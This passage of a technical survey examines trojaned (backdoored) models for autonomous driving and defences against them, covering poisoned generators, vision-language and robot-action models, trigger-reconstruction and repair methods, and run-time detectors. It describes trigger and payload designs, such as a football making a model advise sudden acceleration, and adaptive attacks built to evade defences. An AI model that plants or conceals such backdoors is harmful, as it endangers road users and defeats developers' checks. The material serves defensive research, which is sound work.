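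A magenta square is easy to put on a real sign as a sticker, so this attack would be easier to use on the road than one that relies on faint noise. In the tests, however, the square was added digitally, and the classifier saw only close-up pictures of signs. A car has to find the sign in a street scene first and then read it over many frames as it approaches. The classifier was also trained only on generated pictures. Adding real ones might weaken the trojan, though the attack by Lu and colleagues still worked when half of the training data was real.

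### From close-up signs to whole street scenes

Only the traffic sign results here come from driving data. No experiment contaminated generated rain, snow, tornadoes or road hazards, and none used a driving-video generator such as GAIA-2 or Waymo's version of Genie 3. All the models trained on the contaminated images were classifiers. Object detectors, which locate cars and pedestrians in a full camera image, remain untested.

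The attack could be harder to extend to whole scenes because large video generators compress their frames heavily. The failure of plain fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion shows that compression can remove a fine pattern. A visible object would survive compression more easily, as the erased rider in BadDreamer suggests, but a reviewer could also see it.

Generating whole scenes would also let an attacker add objects that are missing from the labels, which a picture of a single sign would not allow. When a developer generates a street from a description of the objects in it, the description can double as the label, so nobody has to mark every pedestrian by hand. A trojaned generator could draw an extra pedestrian in a yellow jacket whom the description does not mention. Because the label would show nobody there, a detector trained on enough of these scenes might learn to ignore real pedestrians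 in yellow jackets. The six papers do not test this, but a developer could check for it by running an independent detector on the generated scenes and comparing the results with the descriptions.

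## Screening data and repairing models before deployment

Before a model goes into a car, a developer can search the training data for altered examples, or search the finished model for a trojan and try to remove it. A company that downloads a checkpoint can usually check only the model, because the publisher doesn't release the training data. Most methods began as defences for image classifiers. In 2019, Ding and colleagues tested two of these defences against their own attack on image-cleaning models, and neither stopped it.

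### Classifier defences on an image-cleaning model

Fine-pruning requires a trained model and some images that the defender knows are clean. The defender runs these images through the network, deletes the neurons that hardly respond, and trains the rest a little more to recover lost quality. The method assumes that the trojan sits in neurons that clean images barely activate.

Ding and colleagues pruned up to about 30% of the neurons in DeRaindrop, the rain-removal model. They could not remove the hidden task without damaging rain removal, and some of the hidden task survived. In some outputs, the pruned model turned a red light black instead of green, which is still dangerous because a detector may find no lit lamp. They showed four example pictures but did not count how often this happened.

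Fine-pruning's assumption about idle neurons probably fails because DeRaindrop has to redraw the whole image, so mostly the same filters are likely to draw a lamp in the right colour and in the wrong one. Ding and colleagues add that fine-pruning takes far more computation on a generator than on a classifier, and that verified clean data may be hard to obtain.

Activation clustering screens the training set using a model already trained on it. For each example, the defender records the values in one hidden layer (the activations), compresses them, and uses them to sort the examples into two groups. If the trojan clearly changes the activations, the altered examples gather in one group, which the defender can inspect or delete.

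On the image-cleaning data, each group contained half of the altered pairs on average, so the sorting did not single them out. Plots of the activations showed no clear separation either. A classifier's last hidden layer is a short summary of what the picture shows, and a trojan has to change that summary to change the label. An image-cleaning model keeps large maps of the entire picture, and one altered lamp changes them very little. Ding and colleagues needed 40 GB of memory to hold the maps for 800 pairs, and at that rate 100,000 pairs would need 5 TB.

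### Why random cropping might separate trigger and target

As a different defence, Ding and colleagues proposed training on small pieces cut at random from the pictures. An image-cleaning model can learn from such pieces because it can remove rain from one patch of road without seeing the rest of the street.

Cropping makes a triggered attack harder when the trigger and the traffic light are far apart. Suppose each piece is 256 pixels wide and the cartoon pattern is d pixels to the side of the light. Ignoring the edges of the picture and the size of the objects, the share of pieces with the light that also contain the pattern is:

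1 − d/256

At a distance of 64 pixels, three quarters of these pieces contain both. At 192 pixels, a quarter do, and at 256 pixels or more, none do. The remaining pieces undermine the trigger because they train the model to change lights without it.

The attacker therefore has to place the trigger near the light, which Ding and colleagues expected to make the altered pictures easier to detect. If the developer also crops mostly from the centre of each picture, triggers hidden near the border seldom reach the model, and the attacker has to alter more pictures. But cropping would do little to hinder an attacker who chose a trigger that belongs near a traffic light, such as a sticker on its pole.

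Ding and colleagues did not think cropping was enough. In preliminary tests with cropping in place, they could still plant hidden tasks in some models without altering much more data, though they gave no figures. They also suggested flipping pictures and swapping colour channels. Swapping red and green in both pictures of a pair would turn a red-to-green example into a green-to-red one, so the model would train on conflicting examples of lights, but what it learned about rain would stay the same.

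### Reconstructing the trigger of a diffusion model

Trigger reconstruction searches for an input that activates a suspicious model's trojan. With a classifier, the defender can check each class for a small pattern that makes the model assign other pictures to that class. A diffusion model has no short list of payloads to check, because the attacker can choose any picture. PureDiffusion and Diff-Cleanse instead search for the side effects of triggers that, like TrojDiff's, are planted in the starting noise.

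Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, made use of the way such a trojan removes its own trigger. Because the noising steps in training add the trigger little by little, the model learns to subtract some of it at each denoising step, and its predicted noise contains a faint copy of the trigger:

predicted noise at step t ≈ λ_t × δ

Here δ is the trigger and λ_t is the strength of the copy. For BadDiffusion, an attack similar to TrojDiff, Truong and Le derived:

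λ_t = (1 − √α_t) × √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)

α_t and ᾱ_t have the same meaning as in the TrojDiff formulas. The formula for λ_t does not contain the trigger, so the defender can calculate λ_t before knowing what to look for. At the first denoising step, where α_t is 0.98 and ᾱ_t is almost zero, it gives about 0.50. Elijah, an earlier defence, had used 0.5 at that step as a rule of thumb and ignored the other steps.

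If the settings are unknown, the defender plants a trigger of their own in a copy of the model and measures λ_t there. The search for the attacker's trigger then starts from random values and adjusts δ to minimise:

L_shift = average of ‖predicted noise − λ_t × δ‖², over noise samples and steps

In the 2024 tests on CIFAR-10, PureDiffusion's reconstructed trigger often worked about as well as the real one but did not look like it. When the real trigger was a 14-pixel stop sign, it and PureDiffusion's version each produced the payload in 87.5% of samples, compared with 50% for Elijah's version. PureDiffusion's trigger was almost as far from the real sign as Elijah's, at a distance of 38.8 compared with 39.7. The rates are rough because they appear to come from only 16 samples per trigger.

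*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) adds a second stage to trigger reconstruction. A trojaned model tends towards the same payload from any starting noise that contains the trigger, so the defender runs the model from two different noises, subtracts the ordinary noise component from each prediction, and adjusts the estimated trigger, δ, until the two remainders match. In the paper's comparison, this cut the distance between the reconstructed and real triggers from 29.8 to 18.3 and left the success rate at about 93%.

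To decide whether a model has a trojan, the defender generates pictures with and without the reconstructed trigger. If the pictures vary at least five times as much without the trigger, the model counts as trojaned. It also counts as trojaned if the reconstructed trigger differs too much from ordinary noise, since the search on a clean model usually ends with a nearly blank pattern.

Truong and Le tested 200 trojaned and 100 clean models. PureDiffusion classified all of them correctly when the attackers used the default triggers, such as a white box, but it missed some trojaned models when the triggers were more complex. The table shows the share of trojaned models that each defence detected in these harder cases, and the share of clean models that PureDiffusion wrongly flagged. TERD is another earlier defence.

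| Attack | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion | Clean models flagged by PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 25.0% | 11.7% | 92.6% | 0% |
| TrojDiff | 15.9% | 65.5% | 98.3% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 8.2% | 5.8% | 76.2% | 4.3% |

VillanDiffusion extends the same kind of attack to more sampling methods, and nearly a quarter of its models passed as clean. The formula for λ_t also differs among the three attacks. For TrojDiff, it includes γ, the blending factor the attacker chooses, so a defender who calculates λ_t has to guess both the attack and its settings.

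Another result cannot be right as published. Truong and Le flag a model if either of their two checks flags it, so combining the checks cannot reduce false alarms. In a test with several payloads, however, the checks cleared 93.2% and 98.8% of clean models separately and 98.9% together. The figures may come from different runs, or the combined rule may have differed from the one they describe.

The search can also help an attacker. Truong and Le started from a known trigger and used the search to find a stronger version, which always produced the payload after 20 rounds of trojan training. The original trigger did so only about 90% of the time after 100 rounds.

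### Searching for outputs that look alike

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, did without the formula for λ_t. They searched for any pattern in the starting noise that makes the finished pictures resemble one another. A pretrained image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the search minimises:

L_similar = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of pictures

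Clean diffusion models also have patterns that reduce variety, but these usually lead to a blank picture or meaningless noise. The search therefore adds a penalty when a picture's entropy, a measure of how varied its pixel values are, is extremely low or high, on the assumption that an attacker wants a recognisable payload. A model counts as trojaned if at least half of its pictures under the reconstructed trigger are close matches.

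Across 177 clean and 196 trojaned models, detection accuracy was 97% for one group of VillanDiffusion models and 100% for all the others. Without the entropy penalty, accuracy fell to 51% for VillanDiffusion, no better than guessing if clean and trojaned models were equally common.

Both searches would miss the generators that pose the greatest risk to synthetic driving data. Lu and colleagues' trojan marks every picture of the target class during ordinary use, so there is no trigger in the noise to reconstruct. Lapid and Dubin put their trigger in the guiding picture instead of the noise. A trojaned rain-removal model that changes the colour of a traffic light would also evade a search for similar outputs, because its pictures still differ from street to street. However, reconstruction usually worked on Aiken and colleagues' traffic-sign generators.

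### Pruning with a reconstructed trigger

Once Diff-Cleanse has a trigger, it can also guide the repair. The defender estimates how much each channel, a group of weights that acts as a unit, matters to ordinary generation and how much it matters under the trigger. If w is a weight and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, the estimate for a channel is:

importance = Σ |w × g|, over the weights in the channel

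The defender deletes the 1% to 2% of channels where the two estimates differ most, then fine-tunes the model on clean pictures. During fine-tuning, the defender also uses the original model's predictions on clean inputs as a second reference, which reduces the loss of quality.

This lowered the ASR by 78 to 100 percentage points, depending on the attack and model, and Jiang and colleagues describe the remaining effect as close to zero. Pruning without the trigger, by deleting the channels that mattered least to ordinary pictures, required removing 7% to 13% of the channels. The comparison helps explain why pruning failed on DeRaindrop, where Ding and colleagues also didn't know which neurons the trigger used.

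The repaired models' FID rose by 2.8 to 4.1 points. Jiang and colleagues consider this a small loss, but the clean CIFAR-10 generator in the TrojDiff experiments had an FID of about 4.6, which may be typical, and a rise of four points would nearly double that.

The repair also worked when pictures generated by the trojaned model itself replaced the clean pictures. This is convenient for a developer with little real data, but it would be a mistake if the generator also puts the payload in its ordinary outputs, because the repair would then treat contaminated pictures as clean.

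### Restoring fragile channels in a vision-language model

In a VLM, the connector between the vision encoder and the language model is much smaller than either. Developers often fine-tune only the connector, which limits where an attacker who supplies the fine-tuned model can hide a trojan. Two defences from 2026 use the original pretrained connector as a reference for repairing the fine-tuned one.

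Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* that small changes to a connector's weights harm its ordinary answers more when the connector is trojaned than when it is clean. Their method, Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), uses this difference, which they call projection fragility, to decide which parts to replace.

PSR multiplies each of the connector's output channels by two adjustable numbers:

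adjusted output = output × s × (1 + p)

The disturbance p can be at most 0.016 in either direction. In each round, the defender first chooses p to make the answers to 256 clean examples as bad as possible, then adjusts the score s, between 0 and 1, to reduce the damage, with a small penalty that favours low scores. After 1,000 rounds, the most fragile channels tend to have the lowest scores. The defender replaces the lowest-scoring 30% with their pretrained versions.

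The tests covered six trojans in two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, on image captioning and on questions about photographs. Each trojan made the model answer "you have been hacked lol". In all 24 combinations of trojan, model and task, the attack success rate was between 91% and 100% before PSR and at most 1.7% after it.

Much of this effect came from restoring weights, regardless of which ones. When Liu and colleagues restored the same number of channels at random, the ASR of one captioning trojan in LLaVA-1.5 fell from 99.4% to 0.7%, slightly below PSR's 0.8%. Choosing channels by score made a larger difference in harder cases. For a captioning trojan in Qwen3-VL, the ASR was 67.8% after random restoration and 0.3% after PSR.

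Restoring every channel would remove any trojan confined to the connector, but it would also remove everything useful the model learned in fine-tuning. On Qwen3-VL, full restoration cut the captioning score from about 125 to 69. PSR therefore restores only 30% of the channels, a share that may need adjusting for a driving model whose task differs more from its original training.

### Removing hijacked directions

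In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared how clean and poisoned fine-tuning change a connector. Most of the main directions of change were similar in the two updates, less than 30 degrees apart. In each of six trojans, however, one direction in the poisoned update was more than 70 degrees away from anything in the clean update. Their method, OrthoPurify, removes such directions.

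The defender rarely has a clean fine-tuned model for comparison, so OrthoPurify makes a rough substitute. The defender fine-tunes the pretrained connector for eight steps on 64 clean examples. This is far too little to learn the task, but the main directions of change emerge almost at once. The defender then finds the ten main directions in both updates and marks those in the suspicious model that are more than 50 degrees from the clean ones. If W is the suspicious weight matrix, W₀ the pretrained one, and the columns of D are the marked directions, the repair is:

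W_repaired = W − (W − W₀) × D × Dᵀ

The last part of the formula measures how far the weights have moved along the marked directions and undoes that movement. If a weight vector has moved three units in a shared direction and four in a perpendicular marked direction, the repair removes only the four.

The table shows both methods' results for LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The trojans use a fixed patch (BadNet, TrojVLM and VLOOD), a faint overlaid picture (Blended), a slight warping of the image (WaNet) or an invisible signal that varies between images (ISSBA). Each cell gives the values before and after repair.

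| Trojan | ASR, PSR | Clean accuracy, PSR | ASR, OrthoPurify | Clean accuracy, OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9% / 0.1% | 74.8% / 72.9% | 92.3% / 0% | 76.9% / 77.5% |
| Blended | 99.8% / 0.6% | 74.1% / 75.1% | 98.8% / 0% | 67.8% / 65.5% |
| WaNet | 98.3% / 0.1% | 74.5% / 75.5% | 95.7% / 0% | 76.1% / 79.7% |
| ISSBA | 99.3% / 0.1% | 73.8% / 75.3% | 99.2% / 0% | 66.4% / 66.8% |
| TrojVLM | 99.9% / 0.1% | 74.1% / 74.4% | 99.8% / 0% | 75.4% / 76.7% |
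| VLOOD | 94.2% / 1.4% | 41.6% / 26.6% | 99.4% / 0% | 70.2% / 61.4% |

The repairs mostly preserved clean accuracy, except on the VLOOD model, where PSR lowered it by 15 percentage points and OrthoPurify by nine. In the PSR experiments, the VLOOD model already performed poorly before the repair, so a developer would probably have rejected it anyway.

OrthoPurify also reached an ASR of 0% in the other 18 combinations of trojan, model and task. It removed trojans planted by fine-tuning all seven billion parameters of LLaVA, and reduced the ASR of a trojan confined to the vision encoder from 96.9% to 6.8%. Liu and colleagues did not test PSR on trojans outside the connector.

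The two papers report different results for simpler repairs. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on clean captions left the Blended trojan in LLaVA-1.5 at 93.2% and the WaNet trojan at 96.3%, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments it reduced both to 0%. The outcome evidently depends on how the attacker and the defender train, so a repair that works on one team's trojans may fail on another's. Although Zhifang Zhang and Lei Feng worked on both papers, neither paper compares the two new methods directly.

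Each team also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Liu and colleagues simulated the entire PSR repair while planting the trojan, but the ASR after the real repair was still at most 2.9%. Yang and colleagues penalised changes outside the clean directions, which made the trojan's angle smaller. OrthoPurify removed this trojan only after they lowered the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees. A developer who did not expect this attack would have less reason to lower it, although Yang and colleagues recommend the lowest threshold that preserves clean performance.

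LLaVA-1.5 is also the model in which Ni and colleagues planted their football and balloon trojans, so both repairs would be natural to try on a driving VLM, though they may not work. The payload was ordinary driving advice, and the model needs to recognise footballs for legitimate reasons. The trojan may therefore share more of its directions with useful learning than one in which a patch triggers a fixed, absurd sentence. Both repairs also need a clean pretrained model, because restoring weights that the attacker has altered leaves the trojan in place.

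### Repairs on trajectory and world models

Motion prediction data are easier to check against physical rules, because each training example is a set of positions on a map. Messaoud and colleagues tested several defences against their own attack and found that checking for paths that leave the road did not expose every trigger, while clustering looked promising as an aid to manual inspection. The lane-bending attack of Pourkeshavarz and colleagues would probably pass an off-road check, because the attacker alters the mapped road to fit the path, so an independent map would be a better reference.

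Huang and colleagues adapted three existing defences to world models: fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and SHINE. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger for each class of a classifier. SHINE uses explanations of a policy's decisions to find the input features linked to a trigger, then retrains the policy to depend on them less. None of them fully removed the trojan while preserving ordinary performance.

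The original designs fit this attack poorly because the payload is a continuous action rather than a class, and because the fault is in the world model, while SHINE was built to retrain the policy. All of these tests used simulated bodies and robots, so they provide little evidence of how a driving world model such as VaViM would respond to the same repairs.

The next table compares the defences. The last column shows whether the test involved driving data or a model for a driving task.

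| Defence | Trusted material | Reported result | Driving test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning on DeRaindrop | Clean images | Damaged rain removal; some red lights turned black | Yes |
| Activation clustering on image pairs | None | Altered pairs split evenly between groups | Yes |
| Random cropping | None | Hidden tasks still possible in some models | Yes |
| Clustering of trajectories | None | Promising aid to manual inspection | Yes |
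| Trigger reconstruction on sign generators | Not compared | Usually found a working trigger after an intensive search | Yes, traffic signs |
| Fine-tuning against *I2I Backdoor* | Clean images | Trojan almost unchanged | No |
| PureDiffusion | None, but clean models to set a threshold | Detected 76% to 98% of models with complex triggers | No |
| Diff-Cleanse | None for detection; clean or generated images for repair | Accuracy of 97% to 100%; ASR close to zero after repair | No |
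| PSR | Pretrained connector and 256 examples | ASR of at most 1.7% in the main tests | No |
| OrthoPurify | Pretrained weights and 64 examples | ASR of 0% in the main tests | No |
| Three repairs on TrojanWorld | Varies with the method | None removed the trojan without loss | No, simulated robots |

The successful repairs were all on general image tasks, and no driving test in the table produced a repaired model that was both safe and fully useful. The general image tests and the driving tests differ in date and type of trojan, so the newer repairs might work better on driving models than fine-pruning did.

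### Records, signatures and acceptance tests

Developers can gain some protection without recognising a trojan by recording each training example's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has changed it. The record can include a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that almost certainly changes if the file is edited. Comparing hashes would reveal whether an intruder had altered stored clips, but not whether a supplier had altered them before delivery, because the hash would match the file as delivered.

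If one supplier's clips turn out to be poisoned, the developer can also use provenance records to find every model trained on them. For synthetic data, the records must also include the generator's name and version.

A digital signature on a checkpoint confirms who published it and that nobody has changed it since. This would keep a company from mistaking an altered copy of Alpamayo for NVIDIA's own. But if an attacker has poisoned the publisher's training data, the publisher will unknowingly sign a trojaned model. Yang and colleagues point out that when a supplier claims to have fine-tuned only the connector of a public VLM, the buyer can compare the other parts with the public weights. Any difference would reveal tampering.

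An acceptance test checks the model's behaviour before the developer agrees to use it. To look for trojans, a tester can show the model the same scene with and without a possible trigger and compare the outputs. The test has to allow for legitimate reactions, since a football in the road is a good reason to slow down, though not to accelerate.

A few scenes are enough to detect a trojan if the tester chooses the right trigger. The football made LLaVA advise acceleration in 65.2% of images, so five independent tests would all miss the trojan with a probability of 0.348⁵, or about 0.5%. The difficulty is the number of possible triggers. Testing 1,000 objects five times each takes 5,000 scenes, but testing every pair of them five times takes about 2.5 million, and a trigger may also depend on colour, position or movement.

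A trojan is easier to find if it also activates on inputs that only resemble its trigger. The grey-bin trojan that Jiao and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5 also activated in 12% of such scenes, including ones with bins of another colour. A tester who tried 24 independent scenes like these would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one false acceleration. But a single wrong answer might not attract attention, because even the cleanly fine-tuned model made the wrong decision in 28% of ordinary scenes. The tester would need to compare error rates between scenes with bins and scenes without them.

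### What UN Regulation 155 and ISO/PAS 8800 require

Under UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, approval of a new vehicle type depends on the manufacturer's cybersecurity management. The manufacturer must identify and treat security risks, including those from suppliers, test its protective measures before approval, and monitor for attacks afterwards. In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new cars since July 2024.

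An annex to the regulation lists threats the manufacturer must consider, such as staff abusing their access to company servers or someone corrupting software before an update. Both could cover a poisoned driving model. But the annex as adopted does not mention training data, and the regulation does not prescribe trigger reconstruction or any other test for trojans. Whether a manufacturer checks for them therefore depends largely on its own risk assessment and on the questions the approval authority asks.

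ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional type of ISO document, and has no legal force of its own. Under it, developers must define safety requirements for datasets, then verify and maintain them over the life of the system. It mainly addresses errors and inadequate performance rather than deliberate attacks, which the automotive industry handles mainly through a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. A dataset could therefore meet its targets for coverage and label accuracy and still contain a few dozen poisoned examples.

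## Detecting a trojan while the vehicle is driving

A trojan that passes every check before deployment still has to respond to its trigger on the road, and a run-time defence tries to detect that response. The defence has to detect the trigger and replace the payload with a safe action before the payload causes harm. It also has to avoid interfering with ordinary driving, which is difficult because a car makes so many decisions.

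### How false alarms add up

Suppose a driving model makes ten decisions per second, or 36,000 an hour, and the defence wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The number of false alarms is:

36,000 × 0.001 = 36 per hour

If the car braked hard at every false alarm, the defence itself would soon cause a crash. To keep false alarms to one in 100 hours, a detector that checks ten decisions per second could wrongly flag no more than one decision in 3.6 million.

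The car could instead wait for three alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, this would cut false alarms to about one every 28,000 hours. But errors on consecutive frames tend to cluster, so the real gain would be smaller. Waiting also delays the response by at least 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 m.

When the detector raises an alarm, the car could slow down gently or switch to a simpler backup model instead of stopping. The milder the response, the more false alarms the car can tolerate.

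### How TrustVLA finds a trigger and paints over it

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a defence that detects a trigger and tries to restore normal behaviour. It protects vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a driving model of this general kind, but the paper's experiments used robot arms that pick up and move objects.

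TrustVLA reads the VLA's hidden states and attention weights and edits the camera image before each action, so the defender runs the model on their own computer. TrustVLA also needs a small set of clean recordings from the place where the robot will work. It does not need a clean copy of the model, examples of the trigger or retraining.

The defence starts by measuring how much evidence the model has gathered about each part of the image. At every layer, it passes the hidden state of each image token through the part of the model that normally scores possible next words. If V is the number of words in the vocabulary and E the sum of the exponentials of their scores, the uncertainty is:

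uncertainty = V / (E + 2V)

Uncertainty normally varies across the image of a clean scene, but in the trojaned models the trigger made it nearly uniform in the late layers. Fu and colleagues suggest that the trigger adds a shared component to many tokens, which obscures the differences between them.

If two parts of an image have evidence of 2V and 6V, their uncertainties are 0.25 and 0.125, a difference of 0.125. A trigger that multiplies both amounts of evidence by ten reduces the uncertainties to about 0.045 and 0.016, and the difference to 0.029.

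TrustVLA computes one score from this loss of variation, unusual evidence growth, and unusual variation in the first layer. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set from the clean recordings.

After an alarm, TrustVLA searches for the trigger. It looks for image tokens that receive more attention in the late layers than in the model as a whole, then temporarily masks regions of at most 16 tokens (about 6% of the image) around them. If masking a region brings the score back to normal, TrustVLA accepts that region as the likely trigger, fills it in to match its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the model. If no region passes this test, it reports a failure so that the robot can stop safely.

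### Detection and recovery are different results

The main tests used OpenVLA, an open robot model, and four suites of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Each suite had 500 episodes (single attempts at a task) with the trigger and 500 without. The two trojans were BadVLA, which makes the robot fail its task, and INFUSE, which is placed in parts of the model that later fine-tuning hardly changes.

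The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of its normal success that the robot loses when the trigger appears. Without a defence, the ASR was 100% for both trojans in every suite. The table gives the results with TrustVLA.

| Suite | BadVLA detected | BadVLA ASR | INFUSE detected | INFUSE ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 500/500 | 0.6% | 500/500 | 0% |
| Object | 500/500 | 8.5% | 500/500 | 0.6% |
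| Goal | 489/500 | 9.4% | 500/500 | 1.7% |
| LIBERO-10 | 500/500 | 9.5% | 500/500 | 6.3% |

Most of the remaining failures happened after detection. In the Object suite, TrustVLA detected BadVLA every time, but the robot completed 90.6% of triggered episodes, compared with 99.0% of clean ones. When Fu and colleagues told the system where the trigger was, the success rate rose to 97.6%, so the main difficulty was finding the right region to fill in.

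There were no false alarms in 2,000 clean episodes for either trojan. This is a good result for a robot arm but does not establish a rate low enough for a car. If each episode lasted 30 seconds, the test would cover about 17 hours, and a true rate of one false alarm every five or six hours could still produce none in that time.

The threshold also depends on the clean recordings. In a separate test on saved examples, the false-alarm rate averaged 17% when the defender calibrated with five clean examples and 2.5% with 40. Driving conditions vary far more than those of a robot at a table, so a car's recordings would have to cover night, rain, tunnels and low sun.

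The defence also worked on a physical robot, though less completely. When a purple block was present, a robot running a trojaned model, π0.5, succeeded in only one of 30 attempts on each of two tasks. With TrustVLA, it succeeded in 15 attempts on one task and 24 on the other, compared with 17 and 28 when the block was absent.

### What changes in a moving car

Filling in the trigger is reasonable when the trigger is a patch or a stray block, but on a road it may be something the car must avoid. BadDreamer's trigger, for example, is a delivery rider. A distant rider covers much less than 6% of the image, so TrustVLA might treat him as the trigger region and paint him out, which is what the trojan does. Fu and colleagues exclude triggers that cannot be separated from objects the task depends on, and intend the system to stop safely in such cases. A driving version would be safer if it left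 the image unchanged and used the alarm to bring in another component.

The search may also be slow. Each action took the robot model about 0.1 seconds. In clean episodes, the defence added an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds for monitoring, and in triggered episodes its average rose to between 16 and 50 milliseconds. But only 3% to 8% of the actions in triggered episodes involved a search. If the averages cover all actions, the figures for BadVLA in the Spatial suite give a search time of:

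(49.2 − 17.6) / 0.075 ≈ 421 milliseconds

A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 6 m in that time. The low share of searches is consistent with a system that searches once per episode and then reuses the region. As the car moves, the trigger would shift and grow in the image, so the search might have to run repeatedly.

Fu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the trojan to keep TrustVLA's measurements close to their clean values. They ran 50 triggered episodes at each of two strengths of this countermeasure. TrustVLA detected the trigger in all 100, and the ASR was 6.3% at one strength and 0% at the other. These results are encouraging, but they cover one trojan, one suite and one way of evading detection, and Fu and colleagues do not claim protection against adaptive attackers in general.

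### Trojans whose actions look normal

*TMT* (October 2026) introduced a competing detector and retested TrustVLA on three trojans. It calibrated the detectors on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested them on the other seven. TrustVLA again detected every BadVLA episode and raised false alarms in 0.57% of clean episodes.

TrustVLA did much worse on GoBA, a trojan that makes the robot pick up an object of the attacker's choice when that object is in view. It detected 18% of the triggered episodes and raised false alarms in 50.86% of the clean ones. For DropVLA, which opens the robot's gripper when a red dot appears and the instruction contains the word "carefully", the detection and false-alarm rates were both 0.4%. Calibrating on all the tasks helped little. The detection rates were then 18.6% for GoBA and 10% for DropVLA, and the false-alarm rates were about 22% for both.

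A rival method's developers adapted TrustVLA themselves for this comparison, so an independent test might give different figures. DropVLA's trigger is also partly verbal, which is outside TrustVLA's stated scope. Still, GoBA is the closest of the three to a driving trojan, because its individual movements are ordinary and only their purpose is wrong. Accelerating is likewise an ordinary driving action, but it is wrong when a child is ahead.

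TMT's detector learns from clean episodes what the model's input tokens look like and how they change from one layer to the next. It raises an alarm when either differs too much from what it learned. On the unfamiliar tasks, it detected 83.4% of GoBA episodes and 73.6% of DropVLA episodes. It raised false alarms in 8.6% of the clean episodes in the GoBA test and in none of those in the DropVLA test. At 30 seconds per episode, the 8.6% rate would mean about ten false alarms an hour.

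These detection rates also depend on the system having already encountered the trojan, but in a car, the trojan's first activation might cause a collision. The component that monitors changes between layers needs a confirmed attack on a familiar task to determine which layer to monitor. The component that doesn't need a confirmed attack detected only 0.57% of GoBA episodes and 15.2% of DropVLA episodes by itself on unfamiliar tasks.

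### Filtering instructions and adding noise

A simpler defence changes or rejects suspicious input before the model receives it. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested several such defences against their own trojan in *AttackVLA* (November 2025), also on LIBERO's robot-manipulation tasks. The trigger combined a visible popcorn container with the word "magic" between asterisks in the instruction. The payload was a complete sequence of movements, such as picking up a different object, and an attack counted as successful only if the robot carried out that sequence.

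The table gives the average targeted ASR for OpenVLA across the four suites.

| Defence | What it does | Targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 75.35% |
| LLM-Judge | A language model looks for a trigger in the instruction | 54.67% |
| SmoothLLM | Makes small changes to the instruction | 75.63% |
| Random Smoothing | Adds noise to the image | 75.63% |
| Random Smoothing and LLM-Judge | Combines both | 55.95% |
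| Random Smoothing and SmoothLLM | Combines both | 77.50% |
| Safe Prompting | Tells the model to perform only normal tasks | 0% |

Safe Prompting reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0%, but it also reduced the robot's success on clean instructions to 0%. Adding image noise to it gave the same ASR. A car that never moves would also have an ASR of 0%, so a defence's ASR means little without its performance on clean instructions. The published comparison does not report how often the language-model judge rejected harmless instructions.

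The judge performed surprisingly poorly, given that a word between asterisks is easy to spot. An attacker could also avoid the judge by using only the object as a trigger. Li and colleagues found that this version had an average ASR of 50.35% on OpenVLA without any defence, close to the two-part trigger's ASR against the judge.

Fu and colleagues also found that image noise failed, as neither noise nor heavy JPEG compression reduced the ASR of BadVLA or INFUSE below 100%. A popcorn container or a bright patch remains recognisable in a slightly noisy image, and so would a football in the road. Noise might work better against the faint patterns used in some attacks on image-cleaning models.

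Wang and colleagues did not test a run-time defence against their driving trojan, which responds to graffiti and a translated question. Because the translated question accounted for most of the attack's success, the car's software could defend against it by rejecting any question that is not in its usual language. But Wang and colleagues tested each trigger separately only on models trained with that trigger alone, so their results do not show how a model trained with both would respond to just the graffiti.

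A program can also check the model's answer. If the planner accepts only a short list of manoeuvres, it can reject an answer that starts with a story or a notice about a software update. Together with a deadline and a safe default action, this check would limit the harm from the reflection trojan of Liu and colleagues, whose payload is a long, irrelevant opening. These measures would not stop the football trojan of Ni and colleagues, because its payload, "accelerate suddenly", is short and clear and arrives on time.

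### Comparing the model with independent evidence

A component that was not trained on the poisoned data can expose a false output even when the trigger is unknown. This is an engineering argument based on how the attacks work, not a measured result.

To check an image-cleaning model, the car can keep the raw image and run the same traffic-light detector on both the raw and restored images. Comparing pixels would not help, because the model is supposed to change them. If the detector reads red in the raw image and green in the restored one, the car should treat the light as red. This check could catch the altered lights in Ding and colleagues' attack, as well as a restoration model that adds a pattern to mislead later software. It would fail when rain hides the light in the raw image, which is when restoration is most needed. It would also miss a trojan in the detector itself if the detector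 gave the same wrong answer for both images.

A world model's forecast can be compared with the next camera frame. If a rider was visible before, is missing from the forecast and appears in the new frame, the forecast was wrong. This check could detect BadDreamer, but the warning comes late. With half a second between frames, a car at 30 km/h and an oncoming rider at 20 km/h would move about 7 m closer together before the check could give a warning.

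A check for complete disappearance would also miss the samples in which the planned path was unsafe but the forecast still showed the rider in some frames. It would raise alarms on a clean model too, since that model sometimes drops the rider from its forecast, but those alarms could be useful.

The same comparison works for predicted paths. Suppose a trojan makes the predictor forecast that a car travelling at 10 m/s will brake to a stop in two seconds, but the car continues at a constant speed. The predicted and real positions differ by only 0.6 m after half a second, which could be an ordinary error, but by 2.5 m after one second. The check would also flag the predictor whenever a real driver did something unexpected.

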